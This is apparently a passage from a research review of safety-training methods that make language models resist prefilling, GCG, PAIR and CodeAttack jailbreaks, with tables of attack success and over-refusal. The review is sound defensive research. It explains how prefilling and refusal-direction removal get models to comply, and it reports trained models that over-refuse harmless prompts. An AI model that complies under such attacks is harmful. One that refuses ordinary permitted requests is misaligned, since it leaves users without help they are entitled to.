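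None of these figures measures recovery. A prefilling attack fails if the model refuses, but it also fails if the model changes the subject or repeats one word until it reaches its output limit. The DAT models often repeated themselves this way, and the attack success rates for LAT don't rule out the same behaviour. Sorting a LAT model's continuations into the five groups that Akhondzadeh and colleagues used could settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published that test.

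### Different results from the same training

Coalson and Hong provide a second case in which robustness to prefilling improved without training on compliant openings. In each of ten rounds, their method, fail-closed alignment, finds a new direction in the model's activations that the model relies on to refuse, then trains the model to refuse with that direction removed at every layer and position. The safety data consist of 5,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal generated by the original model. These data contain no harmful responses, so they train the model only to begin a response with a refusal and to continue a refusal already begun.

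The researchers prefilled 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Averaged over five models and all five lengths, the attack success rate fell from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent. For Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the rate never exceeded 5.5 per cent and barely changed as the prefilled text grew longer.

For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of prefilling attacks stayed between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent. Yet this model had the best results of the five against attacks made through the prompt, which succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training that deals with prefilling explicitly.

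The spread between models is what one would expect if recovery depends on the shared weights and the loss does not determine it. The training objective was nearly the same for all five models, but they generalised from it differently. These results provide little evidence about the position mask, because the method alters activations at response positions as well as prompt positions. They do show that a model can become much more resistant to prefilling without ever training on a compliant opening, but that a developer cannot rely on this happening.

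### How training on the prompt can affect recovery

Prefilled text cannot change the prompt's activations, so anything the network has computed about a request by the last prompt token is still available when the response begins with "Sure". The response positions can attend to those activations as well as to the prefilled words. Training that strengthens the prompt's influence could therefore also help after a compliant opening.

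*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined this competition inside four small chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last prompt token. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling the response with a short affirmative phrase cut the refusal rate from 100 to 3 per cent. The model's activations still marked the requests it now answered as harmful, with an average probe score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

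To find where the refusal fails, Kwon then added the probe's "harmful" direction to the model's activations during the attack. Adding it at response positions restored refusals in 48 per cent of cases, against 14 per cent for random directions of the same size. Most of the effect came from the early part of the response. In a separate comparison, adding it over the prefilled words and roughly the next seven tokens restored 42 per cent of refusals, while adding it over the second half restored 6 per cent, even at double strength. Adding it at prompt positions had no effect.

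That last result is weak evidence against prompt-side training, because the two interventions are different. The prompt already carried a strong signal of harm, so adding more there could easily have no effect. LAT changes the weights, including those that determine how much the response positions take from the prompt. Kwon altered activations in existing models and did not test any that had been through adversarial training.

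A further experiment blocked attention from the early response to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the share of continuations with harmful instructions fell from 51 to 18 per cent. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other words had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the prefilled words also reduced harmful text from 64 to 25 per cent in the base model, which had no safety training to reactivate. Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly because language models tend to continue the text they are given, and does not depend on switching off a dedicated safety mechanism.

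Prompt-side training would then have to make the request's harmfulness outweigh this tendency. Kwon found tentative evidence that the strength of the harm signal matters. With a weaker prefilled phrase, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. When a refused request was compared with an answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. That is better than chance, but the sample is small, and the two groups may have differed in topic or severity.

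The detailed experiments cover only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and larger models gave less uniform results. Prefilling cut refusals from 98 to 24 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 100 to 15 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. Blocking attention to the prefilled words worked in the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen but did not clearly restore refusals in the chat version. Kwon tested no model near the size of the leading commercial ones.

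Other work suggests that the information needed for recovery remains available long after a response has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. A simple classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones using the activations at those markers, and its reliability increased as the response went on. The activations at the last generated word gave a much weaker signal. A model may therefore be able to recognise a harmful answer in progress without using that ability as it writes the next word.

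Training can also suppress harmful text well beyond the opening without showing the model how to abandon a harmful response it has begun. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, which also resisted prefilling better.

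## Training methods that also cover the response

A direct test of the position mask would require training the same model three times, once with perturbations on the prompt, once on the response, and once on both, with everything else unchanged. None of the studies below ran that test. They vary the training text, the positions where they perturb activations, or the responses used in the loss, and often more than one of these. Some also report ablations (runs that leave out one component), which come closest to separating the effects.

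### Refusals after a harmful opening

In targeted LAT, "Sorry" is never the target after "Sure, here's how". Qi and colleagues, who had found that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens, added training examples in which it is. Each example contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response $r$ and then a refusal $c$, and the loss is

$$-\log P(c \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

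The loss covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. The opening changes the activations just as prefilled words would, without any added perturbation.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this training with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. Prefilling succeeded against Llama 3 8B 82.7 per cent of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.0 per cent after training that included harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. For three other models, training with these openings cut the rate to 0.6 per cent or less.

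Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered input as it already responds to the plain one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, generated 23 harmful response openings for each request in the ClearHarm benchmark and trained models to continue from each opening with their usual response to the request. After training, adding an opening no longer increased the rate of compliance, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The judge could only answer "refused" or "complied", so the result does not show how many continuations were proper refusals and how many were broken text.

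Three other versions of the method match the network's internal states instead of its output, and they failed on prefilling because their losses were close to trivial. Causal attention probably explains the near-trivial losses. These versions compare activations on the tokens that the plain and altered inputs share, which here are the tokens of the request. The harmful opening comes after the request and cannot change those activations, so the training has almost nothing to correct.

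Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used a less direct method, fine-tuning models mostly on the answers that a kind, honest character would give to personality and values questionnaires, plus a small number of refusals. They report that this made the models much more robust to prefilling than standard fine-tuning on refusals did.

### Removing the refusal direction

Many chat models depend on a single direction in their activations to refuse. To find it at a given layer, researchers average the activations at the end of many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreaks work by reducing the activations' component along this direction. In three models, they measured how four kinds of attack shifted the activations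 at the last token of the request. The shifts pointed away from the refusal direction much more strongly than chance would predict. When they reset the component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues subtract the refusal direction from the activations of harmful requests in half of the training passes and train the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the direction every four steps because it shifts as the weights change. Using this direction gives the perturbation a link to real prompts that an optimiser's output usually lacks, and it removes the need for an inner loop. As they describe it, they subtract the direction only from the request and not from the response, so ReFAT is a prompt-side method.

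On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time after ReFAT, 20.7 per cent after targeted LAT and 29.1 per cent after refusal training alone. LAT did better against GCG, which succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time after LAT and 13.3 per cent after ReFAT. The GCG prompts that succeeded against ReFAT often pushed the model into Italian or slang, whereas the requests that define the direction are in plain English.

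Yu and colleagues did not test prefilling, but some of their examples look like recovery. With the refusal direction removed at test time, the original Llama answered a request about identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and then gave the steps. The ReFAT model also opened playfully, with 'The old "don't do this" alert!', but then refused. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that recovery can follow from prompt-side training but not how often it does.

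DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, extends the removal to the response and adds harmful openings to the data. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the removal replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h).$$

An activation with a component of 5 along $\hat r$ has a component of 0 afterward and is otherwise unchanged. For each training batch, the method selects each layer with probability $p$, then each position in a selected layer with probability $p$. At $p=0.5$, it therefore alters about a quarter of the layer-and-position pairs. Xie and colleagues describe these positions as belonging to the model's output, but their pseudocode covers every position in the sequence. Both versions include the response, but it is unclear whether the method also alters activations in the prompt.

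### What each part of DeepRefusal contributes

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each part alone and with both together. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

| Harmful openings in the data | Direction removed in training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 |
| Yes | No | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 |
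| No | Yes | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The second row is the run with $p=0$. Its results match those of refusal training with openings on all seven of the paper's attack tests, so it keeps the harmful openings. Training on openings nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks, but GCG still succeeded half the time, so a model can learn to recover from a prefilled answer and still be easy to attack through the prompt.

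The third row is more relevant to the position mask, because training altered activations at response positions and prefilling still worked as well as before. Every target in this run was a refusal from the first word, so the model was never trained to refuse after a compliant opening. Coalson and Hong's result for the same model, also without harmful openings in the data, is consistent with this. For Llama 3 8B, the text before the refusal therefore mattered far more than whether the perturbation reached the response.

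Only the two parts together stopped GCG. The difference is much too large to be noise, since the standard deviations across three random seeds were between 3 and 8 percentage points. This may be because GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model open with a compliant phrase. A model trained only on openings has learned to recover when the prompt still registers as harmful, but the suffix may weaken that signal. A model trained only with the direction removed has not been trained to recover if the search finds a suffix that works. Training with both parts covers the case where the signal is weak and the response has already begun to comply.

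One result from Xie and colleagues does not fit this pattern. When they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, prefilling attacks succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time, although they describe no change to the harmful openings. They found the recomputed directions unstable, which may have disrupted the rest of the training.

Raising $p$ increases both robustness and over-refusal. The over-refusal figures come from 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and all figures except $p$ are percentages.

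| $p$ | Layer-and-position pairs altered | GCG | Direction removed at test time | Prefilling | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The paper reports $p=0.5$ twice with slightly different figures, which is why prefilling is at 0.4 per cent in the first table and 0.0 here. Training with $p=0.5$ already gives almost all the protection against GCG. Raising $p$ to 1 improves that protection by two percentage points but increases refusals of harmless prompts by 21 points. The harmful openings did not cause over-refusal on this model. After ordinary refusal training without them, it refused 39.5 per cent of the same prompts, about twice as many as after training with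 $p=0$. On Mistral and Gemma, adding the openings slightly increased over-refusal.

### Suppressing the harmful response

In the same tests, prefilling attacks succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time on Llama 3 trained with targeted LAT, and 0.2 per cent of the time on Llama 2 trained with CAT. Neither method trains on refusals after a harmful opening, but both use an away loss. Training can evidently make prefilling fail either by teaching the model to refuse after the opening or by making the harmful continuation improbable. The second approach can leave the model unable to produce a sensible response, as happened with the DAT models that repeated a single token.

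Circuit breakers also work on the harmful response, but through the model's internal representation of it. As the model reads harmful text during training, the loss pushes its hidden states away from those that would normally support a harmful continuation. The method uses no simulated attacker or perturbation. On Llama 3, Xie and colleagues found that prefilling succeeded on 0.6 per cent of requests, GCG on none, and CodeAttack on 45.7 per cent. They also note that models trained with circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish where a clear refusal would serve the user better.

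*Any-Depth Alignment* works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights. It reinserts the markers partway through a response, and if they reveal harmful content, the system can stop the response or let the model reconsider it. A provider can use this with an existing model, however it was trained. It gives no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without the extra software.

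### Many directions at every position

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both remove a single direction, which tends to produce one kind of failure, direct compliance. Chen, Wang and colleagues designed target-free LAT to cover more kinds of failure, such as role-play, code and answers in other languages. Its 64 vectors apply at every token position, which taken literally includes the response. The average change each vector causes at layer 20 forms a column of a matrix $C$, and the inner loop maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values.

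An example with two columns of length 1 shows why this produces variety. If the columns are identical, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0, and the norm is about 1.41. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The objective therefore grows as the vectors' effects become larger and more different from each other. In one trace, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17 to 72 per cent in two steps.

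Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their method with four others on seven attacks, all made through the prompt. The attack score below is a harmfulness rating from 0 to 100, averaged over the seven attacks. Over-refusal is the percentage of prompts refused on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, attack score | Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B, attack score | Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal |
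|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 10.0 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4 | 10.2 | 21.5 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 | 32.3 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| DAT | 6.3 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 15.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 12.5 |

ReFAT and DeepRefusal offer the closest comparison of positions here, since both remove a refusal direction but only DeepRefusal does so in the response. Their scores on the seven attacks are almost the same, which suggests that covering the response adds little protection against attacks through the prompt. However, the two methods also differ in their data, layers and how they compute the direction. None of the attacks uses prefilling, where DeepRefusal should have its main advantage.

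Target-free LAT ranked first on both models. On Llama 3, about three quarters of its lead over DAT comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, and DAT did slightly better on one of the other attacks. An ablation on Qwen supports the idea that variety in the vectors caused the improvement. Training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors from a set of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and better than training with one vector aimed at a fixed response. The lower over-refusal may instead come from the outer loop, which also perturbs harmless prompts and trains the model to answer them as the original model would. Sheshadri and colleagues left harmless conversations unperturbed.

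### Training on the attacked model's own responses

Harmful openings written in advance may differ from the ones a model would produce under attack. Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), the method that Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose, trains on the latter. It uses two copies of the model. The student receives an attacked prompt $\tilde x$, such as a request with a GCG suffix, and writes a response $y$. The teacher is a frozen copy that receives the plain request $x$ and scores the student's response without writing one of its own. At each position, the training compares their next-token probabilities,

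$$p_t(v)=P_{\text{student}}(v\mid \tilde x,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t(v)=P_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

$$d(p_t,q_t)=\sum_{v\in S_t}p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}+p_\perp\log\frac{p_\perp}{q_\perp}.$$

$S_t$ contains the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, and $p_\perp$ and $q_\perp$ are the total probabilities of all other tokens. Suppose that after "Sure" the student gives "here's" a probability of 0.9 and "but" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then 1.15, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Unlike an away loss, this loss also raises the probability of "but".

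The full loss averages $d$ over the tokens of each response and then over the responses that a judge rates as harmful. A second term, the benign anchor, applies the same comparison to harmless prompts, where student and teacher receive identical text. After each round, the student becomes the next teacher, and the researchers generate new attacks against it.

Fixed responses leave the recovery probability undetermined, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues' first two propositions state. Their Proposition 3 describes what matching the teacher can add. For any opening $w$, let $r_S(w)$ be the chance that the attacked student goes on to refuse and $r_T(w)$ the same chance for the teacher with the plain request. Then

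$$|r_S(w)-r_T(w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where $K(w)$ is the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences over the rest of the response. The proof has two steps. Sorting the possible continuations into refusals and non-refusals cannot increase the divergence between student and teacher. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference in probability.

If $K(w)=0.02$, the two chances differ by at most 0.1, so if the teacher recovers 95 per cent of the time, the student recovers at least 85 per cent of the time. But $K(w)$ sums the divergence over all remaining tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K(w)=2$. The bound is then 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. A bound of 0.1 would require an average of 0.0001. The implemented loss also departs from the theorem, for instance by averaging over tokens and merging the less likely ones.

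The bound also depends on a teacher that recovers well, and the first teacher is the model before this training, given its own compliant opening. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the teacher an extra instruction that the request was harmful and it must refuse. They report that the trained student recovered more often than its first teacher, which the bound does not explain.

The results after compliant openings depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, ASD refused explicitly more often than DAT at every opening length tested. On Llama 3 8B, with eight tokens prefilled, ASD refused 6 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for DAT, and both complied 9 per cent of the time. But ASD widened the range of refusals. On Qwen, it made other models' refusals and generic refusals more likely, whereas DAT made them far less likely.

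### Compute, general ability and over-refusal

The methods here that need the least compute don't search for an attack. Each ReFAT training step needs an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT. DeepRefusal computes its direction once and then trains for about 45 minutes on one GPU. Target-free LAT still searches, but it finds 64 vectors together in about 0.8 seconds, roughly the time targeted LAT takes to find one. Its search uses up to 64 times as much memory for activations.

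ASD takes far more compute because it attacks the model with real text. Each round tries about 228,000 attacks, and the reported Llama model took seven rounds, or about 1.6 million attempts. The number of successful attacks kept for training fell from 4,453 in the first Llama round to 13 in the seventh.

The models mostly keep their general ability on multiple-choice tests. DeepRefusal left Llama 3's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 63.6 per cent compared with 63.8, and lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4 to 72.4. Its conversation quality, measured by MT-Bench, fell more, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers reduced Llama 3's GSM8K score to 42.84, but this figure is doubtful because their table lists the same MMLU and GSM8K scores for the circuit-breaker versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which suggests a copying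 error. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured almost no loss on MMLU for the same kind of Llama model.

Over-refusal is the larger drawback. Qwen trained with ASD answered 31.2 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 50.0 per cent with DAT and 84.0 per cent for the original model. Many of the errors seem to be reactions to single words. The ASD model refused 68 per cent of questions that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, up from 8 per cent. One of its answers described ending a Python process as inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it. A Llama model trained without the benign anchor refused every safe prompt after one round.

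ASD compares better with DAT on Llama than on Qwen. After the seventh round, the model answered 44.0 per cent of safe prompts, slightly more than with DAT, and at least one attack succeeded on 8 of 100 behaviours, compared with 47 for DAT. After the third round, the figures were 60.0 per cent and 34 behaviours, also better than DAT on both measures. Part of the difference from Qwen may come from the anchor, since half of Llama's anchor prompts were safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

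### Combining prompt-side perturbation with response-side training

A prompt-side method can supply the attack while a response-side method supplies the correction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried this in sequence by taking the released Qwen model trained with DAT, a prompt-side method, and giving it two rounds of ASD.

| Qwen2.5-14B | PAIR | At least one attack | MMLU | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
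| DAT | 35 | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| ASD, five rounds | 3 | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| DAT, then one round of ASD | 8 | 13 | 77.4 | 42.4 |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | 0 | 1 | 75.5 | 35.2 |

After two rounds, the combined model failed on one behaviour out of 100, fewer than with either method alone. One round may be the better compromise, because it matched five rounds of ASD on robustness and answered more safe prompts.

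The gain came from very few examples. DAT had already made the model so resistant that the first round of attacks succeeded only 144 times. PAIR accounted for 130 of those successes, which explains why its success rate fell so sharply. With so little to train on, the model kept DAT's tendency to give one fixed reply, and the same answer appeared in 99.89 per cent of 100,000 samples. The teacher was also a DAT model, so its replies varied too little to teach the model much variety. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report no prefilling test for the combined model, but its narrow range of replies is a reason to doubt that it recovers well.

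A closer combination would put both parts into one loss. The inner loop of targeted LAT could find a prompt perturbation $\delta$, and the outer loop could then minimise

$$-\log P(c\mid x,\delta,r_1,\dots,r_k),$$

so that the model learns to refuse when its reading of the request is distorted and its response has already begun to comply. DeepRefusal does much the same with a fixed direction in place of $\delta$, and its ablation is the best evidence that the two parts reinforce each other.

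This loss would also weaken the original reason for the mask, which is that the two responses differ. If the harmful continuation and the refusal share the same $k$-token opening, the inner loop could perturb that opening as well as the prompt, and the outer loop could reuse the same perturbation. Training with and without the perturbation on the opening, with the data and losses held fixed, would provide the missing comparison of positions.
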